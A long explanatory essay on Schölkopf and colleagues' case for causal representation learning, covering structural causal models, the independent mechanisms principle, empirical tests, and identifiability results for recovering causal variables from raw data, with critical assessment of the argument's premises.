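# Schölkopf and the Tübingen group's case for causal representation learning in robust AI

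## The argument, its authors and the causal models behind it

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover, from low-level data such as pixels, the high-level variables that affect one another in the world and the relations between them. One of its main advocates is Bernhard Schölkopf, whom the BBVA Foundation lists as director of the Empirical Inference Department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and scientific director of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He and his colleagues argue that today's methods mostly learn correlations, which become unreliable when circumstances change, and that a causal model would be more reliable.

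Two papers set out the case. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) is a personal essay based on several years of talks. Schölkopf begins by comparing machine learning with animals, which can apply what they learn from one problem to the next. Machine learning is good at a narrower kind of generalization, from one data point to another from the same source. He attributes this to the field's attempts to remove useful information, such as interventions in the world and shifts between settings. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) expanded the essay into a technical survey. Only three of its seven authors listed an address at the Max Planck Institute, so "the Tübingen group" is a loose label. The last author listed is Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning.

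Schölkopf came to causality from kernel methods, a family of algorithms that work by measuring how similar pairs of data points are. Dominik Janzing, a friend from his student days who was then working on quantum information, drew him into the subject in 2004 and joined his lab in 2007. Jonas Peters came as a student, and Joris Mooij and Kun Zhang came as postdocs. Around 2009 or 2010 they became intrigued by a story about a neural network that learned to classify tanks by the weather or the time of day in the photographs. The story is an urban legend, but Schölkopf hoped that a classifier that took causes into account would be immune to that kind of error. His Posner lecture at a leading machine learning conference, *From kernels to causal inference* (Schölkopf, 2011), presented the first results and outlined what causal methods could do for two standard learning problems. Bengio started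 from a different goal, which was to get deep networks to disentangle the underlying factors that vary in data. Schölkopf kept telling him that this was a causal question. By Schölkopf's account, their opinions have since converged.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory can prove that learning works if the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

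Suppose a program must learn a rule f that sorts inputs into two classes, and has m labelled examples to learn from. Its training error, R_emp(f), is the share of those examples that it gets wrong. What matters in practice is the risk R(f), the expected share of errors on new examples. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows the distribution. But Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a standard bound that ties it to the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f in the class under consideration satisfies

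R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √( ( h · (log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ) ) / m )

The number h measures the capacity of the class. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can sort in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ set to 0.05, the square root is about 0.058, so with 95% confidence, a line's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most six percentage points. Given unlimited i.i.d. data, some algorithms are also guaranteed to converge to the lowest achievable risk on any problem, though sometimes very slowly.

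None of this holds under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" in this case. The risk R(f) is an average over the training distribution, and nothing on the right-hand side of the bound depends on the new distribution, so the error on the new distribution can be anything from 0 to 1.

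Their stock example is a cow on a beach. If the cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, then grass is evidence for a cow and sand is evidence against one. Both inferences are sound as long as new photographs come from the same source, but a system that relies on them may miss a cow on a beach. Schölkopf and colleagues also cite a real case, in which socio-economic factors in clinics in Thailand reduced the accuracy of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease.

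Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Suppose Alice is looking online for a laptop rucksack, and the shop recommends a laptop to go with it. This is silly, because she presumably wants the rucksack for a laptop she already has. Still, the two purchases are statistically related. Knowing that a customer has bought either item reduces the uncertainty about whether she has bought the other by the same amount, which is the mutual information of the two purchases. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can't capture the direction of causation, which runs from owning the laptop to wanting the rucksack. That direction hardly matters for passive prediction, but a recommendation is an attempt to change what Alice buys, and past sales describe customers who hadn't received such a recommendation.

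### Structural causal models

To represent the missing direction, the group uses structural causal models, which it takes over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, which are its "parents" in a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves unexplained. The usual assumptions are that the arrows never form a loop and that the noise terms are mutually independent. As in a computer program, ":=" marks an assignment, so the right-hand side determines the left and one may not solve the equation backwards.

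An intervention is a change to one or more of these equations. It may fix a variable at some value or alter how the variable depends on its causes. The textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) uses a small example to show how this differs from observation. Let C be the cause and E the effect, with C := U₁ and E := 4C + U₂, where both noise terms follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). C could represent how much a person smokes and E how stained their teeth are, each on an arbitrary scale. Observing E = 2 shifts the mean of C to 8/17 and shrinks its variance to 1/17. Setting E to 2, by bleaching or painting the teeth, leaves C with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because changing how stained the teeth are does not change how much the person smokes.

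Under the same assumptions, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into a product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

This is the causal factorization. Each factor is a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. In the example, the factors are P(C) and P(E | C). Probability theory also allows P(E) · P(C | E), but those factors do not correspond to any process in the world. The group calls such a factorization entangled.

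A machine cannot tell which factorization is causal from data on two variables alone. Across European countries, for example, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might drive both. Peters and colleagues prove that a causal model in either direction can fit any joint distribution of two real-valued variables. Their construction draws a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the number of storks, and then selects the birth rate whose cumulative probability, given the number of storks, equals that random number. This gives an equation, births := f(storks, noise), that reproduces the joint distribution exactly. Swapping the two variables gives storks := g(births, noise) in the same way.

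More data of the same kind will not help, since the recipe works even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. An experiment does help, as does an added assumption, for instance that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise. With three or more variables, patterns of conditional independence can also rule out some graphs.

### What each kind of model can answer

The 2017 textbook ranks models by the questions they can answer, and both papers repeat the ranking.

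| Can the model … | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict on i.i.d. data? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| predict under shift or intervention? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| answer counterfactual questions? | no | no | yes | yes |
| give physical insight? | no | ? | ? | yes |
| be learned from data? | yes | ? | ? | ? |

Physical models, usually sets of differential equations, describe how a system evolves over time, and devising one generally takes an intelligent human. A statistical model is only a joint distribution. A causal graphical model adds arrows from causes to effects, which is enough to work out the effects of interventions. Only counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case require the full equations.

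Peters and colleagues illustrate these with an eye disease. A treatment cures 99% of patients, who would otherwise go blind. The remaining 1% have a rare condition that reverses the effect: the treatment blinds them, and without it they would recover. A doctor treats a patient, who goes blind. From a causal graph with its probabilities one learns that treatment blinds 1% of patients and that withholding it blinds 99%. From the equations one learns more. This patient must have had the rare condition, and would have recovered if left alone. (The doctor still made the right choice on what was known at the time.)

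The drawback of the other models appears in the last row of the table, where only the statistical model has a plain "yes" for learning from data. The stork example is one reason the others have question marks.

### The premises and the conclusion

Neither paper numbers its steps, but the argument comes down to five premises.

1. The guarantees of learning theory hold only for the distribution that produced the training data.
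2. When that distribution changes, it is because one or more mechanisms in the world have changed.
3. Mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another (the independent causal mechanisms principle), and a small change usually affects only a few of them (the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis).
4. A model built from mechanisms therefore keeps most of its parts when conditions change.
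5. Raw data do not come divided into causal variables, but a machine can learn those variables.

Schölkopf and colleagues cautiously conclude that joining causal concepts to deep learning "may be a necessary step" towards versatile AI. The "may" is needed because the five premises, even if all true, show only that causal models are one good route to robustness. To call the step necessary, one would also have to show that no other route exists.

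Later papers with similar arguments vary in how much they claim. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, including Schölkopf, advocate causal methods for managing trade-offs between aims such as fairness and privacy. *Position* (2026), a paper on the website of the CISPA research centre in Germany, goes further and calls causality necessary for balancing such aims. But this claim is about trade-offs and does not fill the gap in the argument about robustness.

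Premise 1 is mathematically true, but little follows from it, because a system can perform well without any guarantee, even on i.i.d. data. If a neural network is large enough to fit every possible labelling of its training examples, then h is at least m. At h = m the square root in the bound is already greater than 1, so the bound rules out nothing, yet networks of this size often predict very well.

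The group's own textbook has an example that makes the same point for interventions. The activity of gene A correlates strongly with some trait of an organism, and gene B shows the same correlation. In both cases, an activity of about 6 goes with a trait value between 12 and 16. A biologist fits the same straight line to the data for each gene and wants to predict what will happen if she deletes the gene, which sets its activity to 0. If gene A is a cause of the trait, the line may well give the right answer, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge, even though the deletion takes her outside the i.i.d. setting. If gene B only shares a hidden cause with the trait, deleting it does nothing to the trait, and the line's prediction is badly wrong. So the table's "no" for statistical models under shift or intervention is too strong if it means that their predictions always fail there. But the biologist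 can't tell from her data which of the two cases she is in.

How often statistical models fail in practice is an empirical question that a few striking failures cannot answer. Schölkopf and his colleagues grant in their 2021 paper that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do well on tests of distribution shift. But they argue that good test scores are not enough, because people who use these models to make decisions need to trust that the predictions will stay valid when conditions change.

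That is a fair demand, particularly in medicine, but it applies to causal models as well. The prediction for a deleted gene depends on having the right arrow between the gene and the trait, and observational data on those two variables alone cannot show whether there is an arrow or which way it points.

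## Why causal mechanisms should stay the same when conditions change

A correct causal graph is of little use in a new setting if every process behind its arrows has changed as well. The Tübingen group's reason to expect otherwise is the independent causal mechanisms principle, according to which the processes that generate a system's variables are separate modules. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen distinguish two senses in which the modules are independent:

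- Influence: changing one mechanism does not change the others.
- Information: knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about the rest.

With only one cause C and one effect E, the mechanisms are P(C) and P(E | C). The principle is then that the way C produces E is unrelated to how often each value of C occurs.

Schölkopf illustrates the idea with the Beuchet chair, an optical illusion in which two separate objects look like a single chair from one particular spot. Human vision normally assumes that an object's shape doesn't depend on where the viewer stands. This assumption is nearly always right, and it fails here only because the viewpoint is carefully chosen.

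### Altitude and temperature

The group's standard example is a set of weather stations in two countries. Altitude affects temperature, and the physics is the same on both sides of the border, but one country may have more high stations than the other. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that in both Austria and Switzerland

T = 15 − 6.5A + noise

where T is the average temperature in °C, A is the altitude in kilometres, and the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Only the altitudes differ.

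| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Mean altitude (standard deviation) | 0.8 km (0.5 km) | 1.5 km (1 km) |
| Correlation of altitude and temperature | −0.85 | −0.96 |
| Best linear rule for temperature | 15 − 6.5A | 15 − 6.5A |
| Best linear rule for altitude | 1.89 − 0.112T | 2.24 − 0.141T |
| Estimated altitude at −5 °C | about 2.45 km | about 2.94 km |

An analyst who learns to predict temperature from altitude in Austria can use the same rule in Switzerland, but a rule for predicting altitude from temperature does not carry over. A reading of −5 °C may come from a very high station or from a lower one that is unusually cold for its height, and the best guess depends on how common high stations are. The second rule therefore depends on a country's geography as well as on physics, and at −5 °C the Austrian version gives an altitude about half a kilometre too low for Switzerland.

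A causal model helps even with the reverse problem of predicting altitude from temperature. The analyst can keep P(T | A) from Austria and combine it with the Swiss distribution of altitudes using Bayes' rule. If the distributions are normal, this gives an altitude estimate of 2.94 km without any Swiss temperature readings.

The table also shows that variables can be strongly dependent even when the mechanisms are independent. Altitude and temperature are highly correlated in both countries, but the rule linking them is the same whatever the mix of altitudes.

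Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that even if the mechanism stays the same, a rule fitted to limited data may not be good enough elsewhere, because the fit is close only where there were plenty of data. With normally distributed altitudes, about 2% of the Austrian stations would lie above 1.8 km, compared with 38% of the Swiss ones. If the true relation curved above that height, a straight line could fit the Austrian data almost perfectly and still fail at many Swiss stations.

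### From independence to sparse change

The idea that causal mechanisms do not influence one another predates the Tübingen group's work. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a model leaves the other equations unchanged. Herbert Simon treated this kind of invariance as the criterion for the true causal order, and Pearl later argued that a mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on the others. Schölkopf suggests that his group's contribution may be unifying these ideas with independence of information between mechanisms.

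Janzing and Schölkopf made that second notion precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. They represent each mechanism as a string and call two mechanisms independent if compressing them together saves no space compared with compressing them separately.

Robustness requires one more assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. It holds that a small change in a distribution usually alters only a few factors of the causal factorization, but tends to alter many or all factors of an entangled one. For example, going from Austria to Switzerland changes the distribution of altitude, P(A), but not the distribution of temperature given altitude, P(T | A). In the entangled factorization, both P(T) and P(A | T) change.

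The independence principle does not strictly imply that only a few mechanisms change at once, although Schölkopf and colleagues present this hypothesis as a consequence of it in their 2021 survey. If ten mechanisms change independently between two settings, an average of one will change when each has a 10% chance of changing, and nine will when each has a 90% chance. How sparse real changes are is therefore a separate, empirical question.

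### Causal and anticausal learning

Independence of information has a consequence that researchers can check against existing data. Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, such as temperature from altitude, while anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effect. Anticausal problems are common. For example, a program that reads a handwritten 7 infers a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image. But the causal direction depends on how people collected the data. If someone labels finished images, the image is the cause and the label is the effect.

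Semi-supervised learning trains a program on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, because labels are harder to obtain. The unlabelled inputs improve the program's estimate of P(X), the distribution of the inputs, but the program needs to learn P(Y | X), the rule from input to output. In causal learning, the input is the cause, so P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) is the mechanism. By the principle, neither contains information about the other, so the unlabelled inputs should not help. In anticausal learning, the input is the effect, whose distribution depends on both the cause and the mechanism, so the unlabelled inputs may help.

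Suppose, for example, that C takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often and that E = C². Someone who knows how C is distributed, and that E rises with C, can work out the rule for C from unlabelled values of E alone. Half of the E values lie below 0.25 and half of the C values lie below 0.5, so an E of 0.25 must come from a C of 0.5. Unlabelled values of C, however, fit E = C³ just as well as E = C². *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) cites a more general result for rising functions without noise. If the slope of the function is unrelated to the distribution of the cause, the distribution of the effect always contains some information about the reverse rule, unless the function simply returns its input.

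Whether a learner can use unlabelled causes (those observed without their effects) to learn about a mechanism depends on its prior beliefs. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) expresses the principle of independent mechanisms as a factorized prior, in which the learner's initial beliefs about the cause and the mechanism are independent. These beliefs stay independent as data come in, so unlabelled causes provide no information about the mechanism. If the initial beliefs are linked, unlabelled causes can still help.

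### Tests of the prediction

For their 2012 test, Schölkopf and colleagues used results that other researchers had published instead of running new experiments. They sorted the datasets by hand and checked where unlabelled inputs had improved predictions. They grouped anticausal datasets with confounded ones, where input and output share a hidden cause, because unlabelled inputs may help in both cases.

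Among eight benchmark datasets, unlabelled inputs helped with most of the anticausal or confounded ones and made no significant difference to the only causal one. Among 26 datasets from a public repository, they helped with several of the anticausal or confounded ones but did not significantly help with any of the three causal ones. The clearest result came from 31 regression datasets, where the output is a number. Errors fell on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156), while the nine causal ones usually showed little improvement (p = 0.6523).

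This evidence is encouraging but limited. A p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest the test can give with seven datasets, but the lack of a significant effect in nine others does not show that there was no effect. The paper describes its sorting of the classification datasets as subjective, which is understandable. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) notes that machine learning researchers still disagree about whether categories cause data or data cause categories.

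In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on language tasks, where it is often clear which text came first. Summarizing is causal because an article comes before its summary, while detecting a reviewer's opinion is anticausal because the opinion comes before the review. The researchers collected published results on 55 causal and 50 anticausal tasks. Unlabelled inputs improved scores by an average of 0.04 points on the causal tasks and 1.70 points on the anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The standard deviation for the causal tasks was 4.23 points, so an average near zero can hide many individual gains and losses. The researchers also warn that selective publication may have affected the results.

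In a controlled experiment, researchers enciphered English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, then added noise to whichever text they had chosen as the effect. Unlabelled inputs raised translation scores by 38 points in the anticausal direction, from effect to cause, but by only 2 to 4 points in the causal direction.

They also tested the principle, using the length of compressed data as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. If the principle holds, describing the original text first and then its translation should take less space than the reverse. It did in five of six datasets, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 11% of the time. For English and French, starting with the English took less space whichever language was the original, so part of the result may reflect the languages or the models used.

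None of this bears directly on robustness, which depends on mechanisms not influencing one another. Jin and colleagues' comparison of domain adaptation, in which a model trained on plentiful data from one source learns to handle another from a few labelled examples, is more relevant. Adaptation improved scores by an average of 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points on 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). Jin and colleagues had predicted a larger gain on causal tasks because a causal mechanism should carry over to the new source. But one could also predict the opposite, because if the mechanism carries over, the original model should already do well and adaptation should add little.

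Pre-training is a harder case for the theory. A model learns first from a large amount of unlabelled text or images and then from labelled examples, and Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that very few labels can be enough. Pre-trained language models summarize well, even though summarizing is a causal task, for which unlabelled articles should not help. The likely explanation is that people use the same grammar and general knowledge to write articles and to summarize them, so the two mechanisms share information. Jin and colleagues mention this kind of confounding, which means that the principle holds only roughly for language, where people produce both the inputs and the outputs.

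### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2019 Schölkopf conjectured that they should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a classifier predicts effects from causes, because such a classifier approximates a stable mechanism of nature.

Schölkopf cites only indirect evidence for the conjecture. One successful defence models how a digit produces an image and then infers the digit from the image. This is a better way to solve an anticausal problem, but it does not show that causal problems are safe. The standard photograph collections count against the conjecture. People labelled them by looking at the pictures, which makes the task causal by the group's criterion, yet attacks on classifiers trained on them work very well. Schölkopf and colleagues concede in a footnote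 that an attack may exploit flaws in the learned approximation of a mechanism. But every trained classifier is an approximation, so the conjecture then implies little protection in practice.

The idea is more convincing when people try to game a system. Suppose a lender scores applicants on their debts and their address. Applicants can improve their scores by paying off debts or moving to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off debts probably makes them more likely to repay a loan, but moving probably does not. A score that used only causes of repayment would therefore be harder to game.

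### Finding planets with a known causal structure

The group's best practical success came from astronomy. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, monitored 150,000 stars for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. The telescope's errors were often far larger than the dimming. Schölkopf and collaborators at New York University noticed that measurements of stars light years apart had similar patterns of noise. The stars could not be affecting one another, so the telescope had to be the common cause.

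Their method, half-sibling regression, predicts the measured brightness of one star from that of many others and subtracts the prediction. Let the measurement be Y = Q + f(N), where Q is the star's true signal and N is the state of the instrument. The measurements X of the other stars depend on N but hold no information about Q. If they are enough to determine f(N), then

Y − E[Y | X] = Q − E[Q]

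The right-hand side is the true signal, up to a constant.

Kepler then lost the use of some of the wheels that kept it pointed precisely, and its errors grew. The failure changed how the telescope recorded starlight but not the stars themselves, so it was a good case for a method that separates the two. The team found 36 candidate planets, and astronomers later validated 21 of them. This shows how valuable a correct causal structure can be, but people supplied that structure. They knew what a star and a telescope were and which of them could affect the other.

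### Objections to independence and sparsity

Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that independence is plausible for natural mechanisms that are not adapted to their inputs. Evolution and human design often produce mechanisms that are adapted to their inputs. For example, a teacher who knows her pupils asks questions that suit them, so the process that generates the questions contains information about the process that generates the answers. Jin and colleagues, who give this example, accept that mechanisms can evolve together but argue that the principle is an idealization that holds approximately. Researchers can also add the missing cause to the model, in this case the teacher's knowledge of the class, if they know what it is and can measure it.

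Lange and Kording object that similar things have similar causal properties. Someone who knows how cups behave also knows a good deal about bowls, which violates independence of information, even though dropping a cup does nothing to a bowl. Treating cups and bowls as instances of one mechanism would preserve the principle, but a learner would then have to find out which things are alike, and independence doesn't help with that.

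Whether a change is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. When a lamp dims, only one variable changes in a model that has a variable for lighting, but nearly all of them change in a model whose variables are pixels. Schölkopf writes that variables suitable for a simple causal model are "probably the exception rather than the rule". Defenders can respond by treating sparsity as a test of good variables and looking for those that make changes sparse. Their claim about the world is then that such variables exist and that future changes will be sparse in them too.

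Finally, independence is hard to test from a single i.i.d. dataset, which contains only one distribution of the cause and one mechanism and so cannot show whether the two vary together. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Schölkopf, replaces the i.i.d. assumption with exchangeability, which requires only that the order of the data does not matter. By Bruno de Finetti's classic theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter at random and then used it to draw i.i.d. data. Guo and colleagues prove a causal version for pairs of discrete variables (X, Y). If the next X is independent of the Y values seen so far, given the X values seen so far, then the data behave as if they came from two statistically independent parameters, one for P(X) and one for P(Y | X).

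Independence of mechanisms can be tested statistically, and the test can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose an analyst has data from two weather stations in the same unknown country. Once she knows the altitude of one station, the altitude of the other does not help her predict the first station's temperature. But if she knows only the first station's temperature and wants to predict its altitude, the other station's temperature does help, because it is evidence of how mountainous the country is. If neither direction passes such a test, either the mechanisms are dependent or there is a hidden common cause.

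The method requires a lot of data. In simulations with two observations per environment, Guo and colleagues tried between 100 and 4,000 environments to find the causal direction between two variables, and accuracy rose to 100% as the number increased. They generated 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four. They call for methods that need fewer environments by using more observations from each. They also built their simulations with independent mechanisms and no hidden variables, conditions that no one can guarantee in real environments such as hospitals or countries.

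Later work on exchangeable data includes *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), which proposes a hierarchical model meant to better represent real two-variable mechanisms. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to unobserved variables and finds that differences between environments are also key to recovering them.

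## When causal variables can be recovered from raw data

The weather example began with variables that people had already chosen and measured, but a camera supplies only pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues write an observation X, such as an image, as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

S₁ to Sₙ are the causal variables, and G is the mixing function that turns them into the pixels X. In a film of a robot arm, the causal variables might be the joint angles and the brightness of the lamp. A learning program receives only X and has to work out the variables, the causal graph that connects them, and the mixing function.

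### What counts as recovery

No program can recover the variables exactly as an engineer would write them down. The data do not determine which joint she calls the first, or whether she measures angles in degrees or radians, because a different G could produce the same data under any such choice. Identifiability therefore means recovering the variables up to harmless changes, such as reordering them or changing their units.

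Let h be an encoder, a function that turns each observation into n numbers, Z₁ to Zₙ. The causal variables are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if every encoder that fits unlimited data and meets the stated assumptions satisfies

Zᵢ = φᵢ(S_π(i)) for every i

where π is a reordering of the variables and each φᵢ is an invertible function of a single variable. The definition that von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues use in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) also requires the learned graph to match the true one after the same reordering. They prove that data from interventions cannot remove the remaining ambiguity. Because the scale is arbitrary, the learned variables cannot reveal what happens if someone turns a joint by three degrees. But the strength of each causal influence, measured in terms of information, is the same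 in every equivalent solution.

Papers differ in which changes they accept. With three variables, a program might return any of the following:

| Identifiable up to | Example of a result |
|---|---|
| permutation and linear rescaling | −2S₂, S₃, 0.5S₁ |
| permutation and nonlinear rescaling | S₂ + S₂³, exp(S₃), S₁ |
| blocks {S₁, S₂} and {S₃} | S₁ + S₂, S₁ − S₂, S₃ |
| linear mixing | three different mixtures of S₁, S₂ and S₃ |

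Block-identifiability means that the numbers learned for a block of variables are an invertible function of only those variables. This is enough for someone who wants to separate an object from its background but does not need to separate its shape from its size.

### Why i.i.d. data are not enough

Suppose that S₁ and S₂ are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45° gives two new variables:

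R₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and R₂ = (S₂ − S₁)/√2

The rotated variables R₁ and R₂ are also independent and standard normal. Any image that is a function of S₁ and S₂ is also a function of R₁ and R₂, since G can begin by undoing the rotation. Both descriptions therefore predict the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of i.i.d. data can distinguish between them.

Now suppose that in another environment the variance of S₁ is 4 instead of 1.

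| | Original environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of S₁ and S₂ | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Covariance of S₁ and S₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Variances of R₁ and R₂ | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Covariance of R₁ and R₂ | 0 | −1.5 |

In the true coordinates one variance changes, but in the rotated ones both variances change and a covariance appears. Adding an arrow from R₁ to R₂ doesn't reduce this to a single change, because P(R₁) and P(R₂ | R₁) have both changed. Anyone who accepts the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis will therefore choose S. The choice depends on that hypothesis, because the data would look the same if R₁ and R₂ were the real causal variables and both their mechanisms had changed. The change also has to affect the variables differently. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated variables would again be indistinguishable from the true ones.

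The same problem arises with distributions other than the normal. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examines attempts to recover independent factors from unlabelled images alone. It proves that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but mix the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one. A method that succeeds must therefore rely on a further assumption about the data. The theorem does not determine whether real images have enough extra structure for a well-chosen method to recover the factors.

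To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors, which unlabelled images don't provide.

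Causal links between the variables add another ambiguity. In the earlier example of smoking and stained teeth, C := U₁ and E := 4C + U₂, so a rival model can treat an image that depends on C and E as a function of the noise terms U₁ and U₂, which have no arrow between them. Suppose dentists bleach everyone's teeth to a random shade, regardless of how much they smoke. In the true model, this only replaces the equation for E and removes the arrow from C. In the rival model, the variable E − 4C, which used to equal U₂, now depends on U₁. So this experiment favours the true model. A new toothpaste that altered only the distribution of U₂ would not distinguish the two models, because both would describe that change equally simply.

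### Three sources of extra information

Neighbouring frames of a film share many of their causes. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, model such a pair of images by drawing a set of independent factors for one image and redrawing k of them for the other. They prove that the factors are identifiable up to permutation and nonlinear rescaling if the program knows k, even without knowing which factors changed. The function that maps factors to images must be smooth and invertible, and which factors are shared must vary enough from pair to pair. For instance, if the lamp stays the same in exactly the pairs where the background does, the program cannot separate them.

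The exact condition is that, for each factor, it must be possible to draw two pairs of images where only that factor stays fixed in both. With ten factors, at least five must therefore change between the two images in a pair, which is hardly sparse. Comparing three or more pairs at a time could presumably relax this requirement. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice, and they used its proof to design an algorithm that estimates from the data how many factors change. They trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot, and found that pairs were enough to separate the factors reliably. But the theorem assumes that the factors are independent, so it does not cover variables that cause one another.

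Researchers can also create pairs artificially by cropping or recolouring an image and training an encoder to give both versions the same output. This is a form of *self-supervised learning*, in which the data supply their own targets. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) calls the factors that both versions share "content" and those that may differ "style". It proves that the content is block-identifiable, meaning that the encoder keeps the content and discards the style but may mix the content variables with one another. The choice of alterations determines what counts as style, so an encoder trained on recoloured images will discard colour even if a later task needs it.

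Interventions can identify individual variables even when those variables affect one another. The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues require perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes and give it a new distribution, as the bleaching did. For two causal variables, three environments are enough: one without any intervention, and one for each variable with a perfect intervention on it. The program need not be told which variable each intervention targets. For n variables, the theorem requires 2n environments, two for each variable, with a different perfect intervention in each. The program must be told which two environments share a target, but not which variable that target is.

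The proof compares probability densities. If two environments differ only in the distribution of S₁, then the ratio of their densities at any given image depends on S₁ alone, because everything else, including the effect of G, cancels out. In the rotation example the ratio is

½ · exp(3S₁²/8)

Written in terms of R₁ and R₂, the same ratio depends on both, so a program that looks for single-variable interventions can rule out the rotated description. (The theorem itself requires a ratio that always rises or always falls with the variable, which is what happens when an intervention shifts the mean of a normal variable.)

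The theorem also requires that G be smooth, invertible and free of noise, that the program be given the number of variables, and that every combination of their values be possible. The "unknown interventions" in the paper's title are also less unknown than the phrase suggests. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to relabelling.

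### How much of this is causal?

All three approaches exploit something that stays the same. Paired images share the values of some factors, and environments share the distributions that no intervention has changed. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show that 31 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one theorem about such invariances. With minor exceptions, the program must be given information about which datasets share an invariance. It then searches for a representation that respects that invariance. This isolates the right variables as long as mixing in any other variable would break the invariance.

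The invariance need not come from a causal intervention. In a simulated test, Yao and colleagues found that methods designed for interventions needed only some distributions to stay the same across datasets. This means more kinds of data can be used to recover variables, but it weakens the case for a specifically causal approach, because a program may find the right variables without causal assumptions. Those assumptions are still necessary for learning the graph, and hence for predicting the effects of new interventions.

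Ng and colleagues require less from the environments by allowing interventions that are imperfect, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. If each variable is a suitable nonlinear function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, they can recover the whole causal graph. But a variable may remain mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly affect all of its effects. With one cause and one effect, for example, the learned effect may still contain some of the cause. Their conditions also require at least eight environments in this two-variable case, compared with three for perfect interventions.

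*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) considers structural causal models of the form X = f(S), where an invertible function f turns hidden sources S into X. Two sufficiently different auxiliary environments are enough to identify both the causal graph and f.

These theorems assume unlimited data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives error bounds for finite samples, but only when the causal relations and the mixing function are all linear. Its interventions hold several variables constant at once, and the program isn't told which. For any two variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Ten environments can be enough for 252 variables, because each variable can be held constant in a different set of five environments, and there are 252 such sets. With interventions on single variables, the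 number of environments needed would grow in proportion to the number of variables.

The method works because a variable held constant no longer contributes to the variation in X. To find the direction that belongs to a given variable, the program takes all the environments in which that variable still varies and finds the one direction of variation they share. It recovers the graph from a further recording made without interventions at two noise levels. The error in the estimated mixing function shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data about halves it.

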